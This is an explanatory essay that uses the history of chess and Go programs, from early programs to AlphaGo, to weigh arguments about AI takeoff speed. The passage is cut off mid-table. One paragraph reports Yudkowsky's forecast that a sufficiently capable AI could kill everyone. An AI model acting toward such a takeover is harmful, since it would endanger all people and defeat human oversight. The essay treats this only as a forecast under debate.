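# Did game-playing AI improve smoothly or in jumps, and what does that mean for takeoff speed?

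## What takeoff speed means and how a jump is measured

In writing about AI risk, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to abilities, or effects on the world, far beyond it. Researchers have argued for almost two decades about how long that period will last, and a fair share of the argument has been about board games. People have recorded the strength of chess and Go programs from beginner level to a level no human can match, and few other records of machine ability cover such a wide range.

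The two sides draw on different games. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), expects a gradual takeoff and points to chess programs, which improved steadily for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an abrupt one and points to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and was much stronger than earlier Go programs. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), discusses these alongside their other favourite precedents: ships, computers and world output for Christiano, and nuclear weapons and Bitcoin for Yudkowsky. Alexander complains that with so many things to compare AI to, anyone can get the answer they want. That complaint applies to games too, but playing strength can be measured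 numerically.

### Soft and hard takeoff

A soft or slow takeoff takes years, and weaker systems change the world a great deal before the strongest arrive. A hard or fast takeoff happens within months, days or less, with little warning from the effects of earlier systems. Its extreme form is nicknamed "foom".

Takeoff speed matters because it affects what is worth doing now. In Alexander's account, a soft takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, though no single actor steers the outcome. In a hard takeoff, the safety work has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever holds the first system controls what follows. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

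Writers use takeoff terms inconsistently, and Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by duration: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. A five-year takeoff, soft by the definition above, is therefore only "moderate" for Bostrom. The economist Robin Hanson is usually counted as a believer in slow takeoff, yet he has argued that AI could make the economy double within months. He rejects the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), points out that a "slow" (smooth) takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because early AI already speeds up the research that leads to later AI.

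In 2018, Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano expects the world to go through a period of growth far faster than any in modern experience before output doubles in a single year. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful.

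AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI, applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output to see whether growth had ever been fast by this test. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are sparse and rough, so the two early cases are less trustworthy than the finding that there were no later ones.

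Yudkowsky does not think the test measures the right thing. In his 2021 chat exchange with Christiano, he readily predicted that no four-year doubling would come first. His central expectation was that growth would stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently capable AI killed everyone, because regulators and institutions would keep the intermediate systems from being used widely enough to affect output noticeably. AI ability could then climb for years while economic growth barely changed. The test would register a hard takeoff, but that result would be little evidence of whether the underlying technology had jumped.

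### Ability, effects and elapsed time

That disagreement is partly about AI and partly about which quantity is supposed to change suddenly. People switch between at least three candidates.

A jump in ability, usually called a *discontinuity*, is a single advance that lands well above the earlier trend. Ability here means measured performance at a task, which can break from its trend even when the underlying technology contains little that is new. Yudkowsky argues that only a small part of AlphaGo was an innovation over earlier AI, yet the program broke the trend in Go performance. A gradual accumulation of techniques is therefore weak evidence that the resulting ability will also improve gradually.

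Another kind of jump is in AI's effects on the world. It can happen while ability rises smoothly, if ability crosses some threshold of usefulness. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable. Yudkowsky's real-world example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its second version was the first one good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Ability can also jump without immediately affecting the world. A car that drives itself perfectly has no effect on traffic until the law allows it on the road.

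The last is a short time between two levels, say from human-level AI to something vastly better. This needs no jump of any kind, only steep growth. The standard story about hard takeoff is of this sort: AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it might look like one from outside. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.)

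Under Christiano's test, smooth progress does not guarantee a slow takeoff. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year without AI, while AI's contribution grows by a constant factor every year, with no jumps.

- With a factor of 2.5, the first one-year doubling begins when AI adds 200 units, and takes total output from 300 to 600. Four years before it began, the total was 105. Output had already nearly tripled, so the takeoff is soft.
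- With a factor of 4, the first one-year doubling begins when AI adds only 50 units, and takes the total from 150 to 300. Four years before it began, the total was 100. No four-year doubling came first, so the takeoff is hard.

Both curves are smooth exponentials. The dividing line is growth by a factor of just under three a year. Showing that AI ability always improves without discontinuities would not rule out a hard takeoff in Christiano's sense.

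AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues for measuring takeoff by progress in the physical world. The classic definition measures the time from AGI to superintelligence, but both are hard to define. Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* instead supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. It measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, physical technology hardly advances for some months while the software improves itself, and then centuries of progress happen within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable, but over years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither scenario.

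Chess and Go provide evidence about AI's ability and how long it takes to improve from one level to another. They provide very little evidence about AI's effects, since a superhuman Go program barely changes the economy.

### Measuring strength at chess and Go

Games are, however, unusually good for measuring ability. The rules stay fixed, so programs from the 1980s and the 2010s face the same task and can even play each other. The records go back decades. Programs can also play humans of every standard, whose strength is known, so a program's level can be measured against people as well as other programs.

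Chess players and programmers measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap *d* | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
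| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 230 | 0.266 | 79% |
| 400 | 0.100 | 91% |

Each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. This makes very large gaps hard to measure from results. By the formula, a program that wins 999 games out of 1,000 is about 1,200 points ahead of its opponent, but if it won 998, the estimate would be about 120 points lower. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so 2,500 on one list may not mean the same strength as 2,500 on another.

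Go has an older ranking system. Ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan ranks, usually 1 to 7. Professionals have separate ranks, from 1 to 9 dan. The weaker player can place handicap stones on the board before play begins, which amount to free moves. One stone offsets roughly one amateur rank, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots results against humans of known rank, treats each professional rank as a third of a stone, so fewer than three stones separate a 1 dan professional from a 9 dan. Handicaps also help with lopsided matches, because enough stones can make them nearly even.

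Go ranks convert only roughly to Elo points. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates one amateur dan on the Go server KGS with about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. When a 1 kyu plays a 2 kyu, the American Go Association's rating system predicts that the stronger player wins 83% of the time, while the European Go Federation's predicts 71%. Under the Elo formula, those win rates correspond to gaps of about 280 and 160 points, for nominally the same difference of one rank.

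### Sizing a jump

A large gain in rating counts as a discontinuity only if it is large compared with what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump in years. It establishes the trend up to the last data point before the advance, subtracts the progress that the trend predicted from the progress that occurred, and divides the excess by the trend's yearly rate.

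Suppose the best program has been gaining 50 points a year, and then a new one gains 250 in a single year. The trend predicted 50 of those points, so the excess is 200, which is a jump of four years at the old rate. Progress that only makes up for a period of stagnation doesn't count, because the method subtracts the time that passed. If a field stands still for a hundred years and then makes a hundred years' worth of progress at once, the measured jump is zero.

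AI Impacts reports a discontinuity only when it reaches ten years, and calls it large at a hundred. Even ten-year jumps seem to be rare across technologies. The program in the example falls well short of ten years; it would have needed to gain 550 points in the year, enough to score 96% against its predecessor. AI Impacts puts the 2007 rise in chess ratings, a real case similar in size to the example, at a bit over five years.

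The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what the trend was. Suppose the record had instead risen by 20 points a year for a decade and then by 100 a year for two years, before the same 250-point gain. Averaged over all twelve years, the old rate is 33 points a year, and the jump comes to six and a half years. If the last two years mark a new, faster phase, the old rate is 100 and the jump is a year and a half. If they are dismissed as a fluke, the old rate is 20 and the jump is eleven and a half years, which could be reported as a discontinuity. Researchers at AI Impacts assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly show something else, and they accept a faster phase after two quick steps in a row, which here would favour the smallest of the three figures. They acknowledge that the choice rests on judgement. They also keep a separate label,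 "robust", for cases where a researcher judges that the advance clearly left an established trend, because it is unsurprising for a point to miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

The size of a jump, when measured in years of progress, also depends heavily on how fast the field was improving beforehand. If programs had been gaining 5 points a year, a gain of 55 in one year is a ten-year discontinuity, even though the new program would score only 58% against the old one. At 200 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of 2,200 points in one year.

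## Chess programs and their steady gain in rating

Chess, Christiano's example of gradual progress, is the better documented of the two games. Programmers have written chess programs since the 1950s, and testers have rated them systematically since the 1980s, so anyone can check most of the rise in ratings year by year.

### From hand-worked moves to desktop champions

Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote rules for a chess-playing machine in 1948, before any computer could run them. Turing carried out the steps by hand. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report that he took 15 to 30 minutes per move and looked only two moves ahead. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played complete games on an IBM mainframe, taking eight minutes a move. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives it a rating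 of about 800, a human beginner's level, but takes the figure from a chart with no stated source. Most ratings from before the 1980s are similarly unreliable.

Ten years later, MacHack was the first program to enter a tournament, and scored one draw and four losses against amateurs. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) rates an early version at about 1,500, the level of an average club player. In 1978 CHESS 4.7 lost a match to the Scottish master David Levy but won one game, which *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) counts as the first serious win over a master. Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. IBM upgraded it heavily, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½.

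Chess computers sold to the public were far weaker. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 of them at once and won every game. Software on an ordinary desktop machine did not pass the human record, Kasparov's 2,851, until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list. Magnus Carlsen has since raised the human record to 2,882.

### Why faster computers gave regular gains

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches. The evaluation is a quick estimate of who is winning, based on things like material and king safety. Looking further ahead corrects mistakes in that estimate, because a threat that the evaluation misses may be obvious two moves later.

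Depth is expensive. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. In general, if each extra turn multiplies the work by *b*, a computer that can examine *N* positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

Computing power that grows by a fixed percentage each year therefore adds a fixed amount of search depth each year. If each extra turn of depth also adds a fixed number of rating points, the rating rises in a straight line.

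Ken Thompson tested the second condition in the 1970s by having versions of the program Belle play each other at different search depths. Searching an extra turn ahead was worth about 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Each extra turn took roughly six times as much computing, so a tenfold increase in computing should have been worth 200 / log₁₀ 6, or about 257 points. Deep Blue's designers used a figure of 200 when they planned their hardware. In a 2022 paper, a different Thompson and colleagues collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing went with 242 extra points.

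They also found that the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 points by which ratings actually rose. The 242-point figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were also improving their software over the same decades and some of the correlation could be due to those improvements. Still, the relationship explains how exponential growth in computing power could produce a linear rise in ratings.

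### The Swedish list

The most useful record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against each other on standard hardware from the 1980s until it closed its list at the end of 2023. The games were slow, and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) specifies two hours for the first 40 moves. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumed a linear trend, and looked for departures from it. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years, which AI Impacts thought notable because progress was otherwise so regular.

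| End of year | Top program | Rating | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2,138 | 85 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2,418 | 40 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2,709 | 73 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 | 38 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3,241 | 1 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3,502 | 52 |

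"Regular" fairly describes the gains over decades but overstates how steady they were over shorter periods. The pace roughly halved or doubled several times before 2008, and ratings barely rose in the five years after. A line fitted to any six years of this list would often have been wrong about the next six.

The top rating rose by 1,304 points from 1984 to 2007, or 57 a year, and then by 303 in one year. Subtracting the 57 points expected from the trend leaves 246, or 4.3 years of progress at the old rate. The jump came between the year-end lists of 2007 and 2008, which may be why AI Impacts' page on its method dates it to 2007. That page's figure of just over five years may come from dividing all 303 points by 57, which gives 5.3, without first subtracting the expected 57. Counting only the slower period from 2001 to 2007 as the trend raises the jump to seven years, which is still short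 of a ten-year discontinuity.

### Two causes of the 2008 jump

Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list at the same time as the association moved leading programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a four-core 2.4 GHz machine with eight times the memory. Without other lists, it would be very hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

AI Impacts quotes an analysis by its researcher Katja Grace, who compared the Swedish list with two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT. Neither of those changed its hardware at the time, and both recorded large jumps when Rybka 3 appeared. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the change of hardware, and the Swedish jump was larger than the others by roughly that amount. So about 120 points of the 303-point Swedish jump came from hardware and about 180 from Rybka 3.

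The hardware part came mostly from how the association ran its tests. Computers got faster throughout, but the list's leaders ran on the same model of processor at the end of every year from 2001 to 2007. Several years of hardware progress then reached the list all at once.

Taking out the 120 points shrinks the jump less than a comparison with the 57-point trend implies, because that trend includes faster hardware and the remaining gain came from software alone. From 2001 to 2007, with the processor fixed, the top rating rose by only 38 points a year. Against that rate, a gain of 183 points is a jump of just under four years.

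*The New Chess World Champion* (2014) credits much of Rybka 3's gain to Larry Kaufman, a chess master who worked on the program with its author, Vasik Rajlich. Kaufman used a fairly mundane method, tuning the evaluation function by trying out changes in actual play. Rybka 3 was not a new kind of chess program, but it produced the sharpest rise in the list's later history. The top rating then stood still, and by the end of 2013 it was about 35 points below the extended 1984–2007 trend line. In effect, Rybka 3 had delivered several years of ordinary progress early.

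### Deep Blue was never on the list

The association tested commercial chess computers and desktop software. Deep Blue was a different kind of machine, with 480 specialised chess processors, and it examined 200 million positions a second. It never played a game for the Swedish list, so the list's smooth graph is no evidence that Deep Blue fitted the trend.

A rough calculation suggests that it did not. The list's top rating was 2,337 at the end of 1996, after rising by 59 points a year since 1984. If Deep Blue was as strong in 1997 as Kasparov at his best, adding it would have raised the top rating to 2,851, a gain of 514 points in a year. The excess over the usual yearly gain equals nearly eight years of progress at the earlier rate, almost twice the jump of 2008.

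That estimate has a wide margin of error. AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's match win does not show that it had a higher rating than Kasparov, and in six games, turning one win into a loss changes the estimated gap by more than 100 points. The association did not calibrate its ratings against human players until 2000, so its earlier figures may not be comparable with Kasparov's rating. If Deep Blue's rating on the Swedish scale should be about 130 points higher, the jump would reach ten years of progress.

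Deep Blue looks much less abrupt when compared with its own predecessors. When Deep Thought beat Larsen in 1988, the best program on the Swedish list was rated 1,993. One game proves little, but purpose-built machines had probably been hundreds of points ahead of home computers for a decade. IBM's engineers also knew roughly how much more computing would improve a machine's play, and they added a great deal of it. Deep Blue was a surprise to people who had extrapolated from desktop programs, which reached Kasparov's level nine years after Deep Blue did. A trend in widely available products can be smooth and still give a poor forecast of what the best-funded project will do.

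### The argument about neural networks

In a chat that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published in 2021, Christiano asked how Yudkowsky expected a graph of chess strength over time to look, and whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. A neural network learns to evaluate positions from examples, whereas older programs used rules written by people. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose a bit for Deep Blue, levelled off, and then jumped for "the Alpha series", DeepMind's game-playing programs. He added that he had no strong opinion about chess, and that DeepMind had been aiming more at generality than at raw strength. The next day Christiano posted the Swedish ratings. He thought the last entry used only the first version of neural evaluation, and said he didn't know the full impact either.

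DeepMind's AlphaZero, the obvious candidate for a jump, taught itself chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives the result of the 100-game match as 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Chess players found AlphaZero's style astonishing, but its score of 64% corresponds to a gap of only 100 rating points, less than two years of progress at the Swedish list's long-run rate. AlphaZero also ran on Google's specialised chips, so not all of the gap was due to better software.

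AlphaZero was remarkable for its learning, going from random play to stronger than Stockfish within hours on a very large amount of hardware. This hardly shows on a graph of the best available chess strength, because other programs had already reached a similar level over sixty years of development.

Stockfish 12 brought neural evaluation to ordinary users in September 2020. Its network is small and takes little compute to run. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. The developers trained the network on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had evaluated. They took the idea from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

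The new evaluation made the program slower but stronger. According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, it ran at about half the speed of the old version, though still above 50 million positions a second. The first tests showed a gain of more than 80 Elo points, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the finished release gained 130 points over Stockfish 11. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Kaufman, by then working on the rival engine Komodo, estimated that the old version would need three to four times the speed to keep up.

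*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which uses Stockfish's test results to study returns to research, describes a notable discontinuity in 2020 and attributes it to the neural evaluator. The jump was not large by AI Impacts' standard, though. Stockfish's developers calculated that the engine gained about 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021. At that rate, 130 points is about a year and a half of progress, before subtracting the gains expected in the months between the releases. The 80 includes the jump, so the earlier rate must have been lower, but even at half that rate the jump would equal little more than three years of progress. Kaufman's estimate gives a similar result: at growth of 38% a year, chess programs take a bit over four years to get four times the computing.

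The jump almost disappears on the Swedish list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) puts Stockfish 11 at 3,537 and Stockfish 12 at 3,555, a difference of 18 points with error bars of about 30 on each. The step from Stockfish 10 to 11 had added 23 points. The refined networks that Christiano wanted to see made little difference. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, led in May 2022 with 3,591. A newer version reached 3,610 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), becoming the first program to pass 3,600. The top rating had been 3,573 at the end of 2020, so it rose by about 15 points a year, roughly a quarter of the old pace, while engine after engine adopted neural networks.

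Yudkowsky's guess therefore fits poorly with the graph Christiano posted, which omits Deep Blue and bends downwards after neural evaluation arrives. It fits better with the data the graph leaves out, since Deep Blue was probably far above the desktop trend and the neural evaluator was a clear step up for Stockfish. Christiano seems to have been right about the sizes of these advances, because neither appears to equal ten years of progress, although Deep Blue comes close enough to leave this uncertain.

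A modest gain in engine strength may have had some effect on human chess. *Technology Shocks* finds that the share of draws in classical games was roughly flat from 2015 to early 2020 and settled at a higher level after the pandemic. By then, players had had Stockfish 12, a free and much-improved engine, on their laptops for almost a year. Stockfish 12 is only a possible explanation for the rise, because the pandemic interrupted tournament play around the same time and the two effects are hard to separate.

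### Ratings near the top

The difference between 130 points and 18 comes largely from how the testers ran their games. Stockfish's developers made their first comparison in games where each side had ten seconds, plus a tenth of a second per move. When each side has hours, both versions make fewer mistakes and more games end in draws, which narrows the rating gap. Better hardware also has a smaller effect than it once did. In the May 2022 list, Stockfish 9 is rated only 37 points higher on the association's eight-core machine, introduced in 2017, than on its machine from 2008. The previous change of machines had raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

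Testers now have to make draws less likely, so Pohl (2026) starts games from positions chosen to avoid them. In these tests, Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, is rated 3,811, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is rated 3,905. That is an average gain of 29 points a year, with no jumps, as successive releases are 11 to 30 points apart. Even with these openings, 63% of the 27,000 games were draws, and Black won 40 games.

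Rating lists without such measures can show almost no improvement in the same engines. The forum thread *Chess AI engine in 5 years* quotes CCRL ratings between 3,802 and 3,808 for every version from Stockfish 15 to Stockfish 17. Yet the developers measured a gain of up to 50 points from version 15 to 16, and *Chessformer* (2026) cites another 46 for the 14 months from 16 to 17. The same paper reports that a new network design made Leela over 100 points stronger than an older Leela network. Stockfish would need more than two years to gain that much at its recent pace, but the 100 points are not a gain over the strongest engine available. The redesigned Leela later beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

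Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, thinks chess ratings have a ceiling. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so an engine that always finds a drawing line cannot lose to any opponent. Because ratings depend on results, an engine that never loses limits how far any other can be rated above it. This reasoning holds if chess is indeed a draw, but the figure of 4,000 is much less secure because it depends on the rating scale. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3,692, and Pohl rates it at 3,875. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 3,829 for one set of shuffled starting positions and 4,093 for another, where an engine called Reckless leads with 4,101. These ratings of a single program differ by up to about 400 points, as much as the Swedish list's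 leaders typically gained in seven years.

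## Go programs and the size of AlphaGo's jump

Go had no equivalent of the Swedish rating list for chess programs, so we have to estimate progress from handicap games, the ranks that programs earned on Go servers and programmers' own guesses. Before about 2005, this record is much rougher than the one for chess. Programs took nearly forty years to reach weak amateur level, then about six more to reach strong amateur level. AlphaGo then went from beating the European champion to beating the world's top-ranked player in under two years.

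### Slow gains from 1968 to 2006

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program, in 1968, for a thesis on pattern recognition. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Zobrist's program could just beat a beginner. Jon Diamond's 1973 program played at about 20 to 25 kyu. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox started another in 1972, and by the time they described it in 1978, it had beaten a 22 kyu player.

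The methods that worked for chess did badly at Go, partly because Go has many more legal moves per turn. Silver and colleagues put the number at about 250, against 35 in chess. At those rates, a program that examines every legal move can look almost six moves ahead in chess by searching a billion positions, but fewer than four in Go.

Evaluation was a bigger obstacle. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is winning by counting pieces. In Go every stone is the same, and its value depends on the pattern around it, which programmers struggled to express as rules. Looking further ahead helps a program little if it can't evaluate the positions it reaches. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors barely helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. ChessBase (2016) compares the best programs of that time to chess players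 rated 1,400 to 1,600 at most.

From 1987, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered the winner of its annual computer Go tournament prizes for beating inseis, trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan strength. The prizes were larger for smaller handicaps, and a win without any handicap would have earned over a million US dollars. When the sponsorship ended, after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

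Results from this period conflict. At the end of 1997, three inseis each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program, and two of them lost. If the inseis were about 6 dan, Handtalk was about 6 kyu. Yet in 1998 very strong players could still beat programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones. If those players were also about 6 dan, the programs they beat were closer to 20 kyu. A player who understood a program's weaknesses could give it far more stones than a typical opponent could.

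### Monte Carlo tree search and the climb to 6 dan

Programmers got around the evaluation problem with the Monte Carlo method, in which a program finishes the game many times from a position with random moves and counts how often each side wins. This works without a way to judge unfinished positions because the winner is clear at the end of a game. Bruno Bouzy tried the idea in Go without success. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined it with tree search. His program, Crazy Stone, kept a tree of the moves it had tried and recorded how often each one led to a win. It ran more of its later simulations on the promising branches, while still sampling neglected ones. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related method the same year.

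More computing power now meant more simulations and better estimates, so Go programs could benefit from faster machines again. Within two years they were winning handicap games against professionals. These are the main wins that the British Go Association lists:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones given to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo, on a supercomputer | 8 dan professional | 9 |
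| 2008 | Crazy Stone, on a personal computer | 4 dan professional | 8 |
| 2010 | MoGo, Many Faces of Go | Professionals | 7 |
| 2010–11 | Zen | Professional | 6 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan professional | 5, then 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, professional | 4 |
| June 2013 | Zen | A top professional | 3 |

The handicap fell from nine stones to three in five years, although it isn't clear how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games. Programs' ranks rose similarly on the KGS server, where they played ordinary members. Zen reached 3 dan there in 2010 and, in games with 15 seconds per move, 6 dan in 2012.

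Progress then seems to have slowed. In 2014 Crazy Stone played Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, without a handicap. It won the first game but lost the match. Zen played him in October 2015 and also won the first game, but lost the match 3–1. Three years after Zen first reached 6 dan on KGS, neither program had ranked higher there.

### One stone a year

Grace (2013) concluded in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Most later arguments about AlphaGo start from this figure, which combines several weak sources.

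In the Ing prize games, programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. Zen's KGS rank rose by nearly one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. For earlier decades, Grace used rough estimates from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data from before programs played on KGS were poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

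KGS ranks are better evidence, though owners tended to use more powerful hardware for important competitions. The one-stone rate therefore has good support for only a few years, soon after the most productive new idea in the field's history. Progress before 2006 was also slower than the three-decade average. At 230 Elo points per rank, one stone a year is about four times the 57 points a year that chess programs gained on the Swedish list.

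### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to suggest moves worth examining and to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the networks in stages.

The first was a *policy network*, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS server. It learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. DeepMind also trained a cruder predictor for playing games out quickly, which was right 24% of the time but ran about 1,500 times as fast.

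A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without searching through future moves, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2 dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

DeepMind trained the *value network* last. It predicts the winner from a position, providing the evaluation function that earlier programmers had been unable to write. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, the network memorised the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and using only one position from each. A single evaluation by the resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and needed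 15,000 times less computation.

To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed the tree of moves examined so far, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Likely moves that the search has neglected therefore get a large bonus.
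2. When it reached a new position, it used the policy network to give each possible next move its probability P.
3. It evaluated the new position with the value network, played one fast game from there to the end, and averaged the two results.
4. It used that average to update Q for every move along the path.

At the end of the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. The search used the original policy network, although the improved copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this worked better because human games cover a wider range of promising moves, while self-play training narrows the network's choice to a single move.

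DeepMind's tests with parts of AlphaGo switched off show how much its two networks contributed. Running on one machine, AlphaGo was rated 1,457 with neither network, well below Crazy Stone's 1,929. Its rating rose to 2,416 with the policy network and 2,890 with both. If DeepMind had released the policy network a year before the value network, the Go record would show two steps of a little under 500 points instead of one of 961.

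### Three matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional who had won the last three European championships. It won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal games. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. Against other programs, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games, and it won 77% of games in which it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. Zen also lost to the amateur Dickhut in October 2015.

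DeepMind's comparison left out two newer rivals. Programmers began trying deep neural networks in Go in late 2014. Facebook had only one or two people working on Go, but its program darkforest, which combined a neural network with tree search, reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So the best program other than AlphaGo was perhaps one rank stronger than DeepMind's chart implies, and it was improving quickly. Go programs would probably have set new records in 2016 without AlphaGo, though one rank is a small part of AlphaGo's jump.

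A stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In January 2017 a third version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, played with short time limits. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes him as the top-ranked player at the time, and *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) identifies the winning version as Master. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match and announced AlphaGo Zero in October.

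The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, except for Crazy Stone's, which comes from the 2016 paper. All the programs had five seconds per move.

| Program | Best-known opponent | Result | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | | | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 3,144 | 1,215 |
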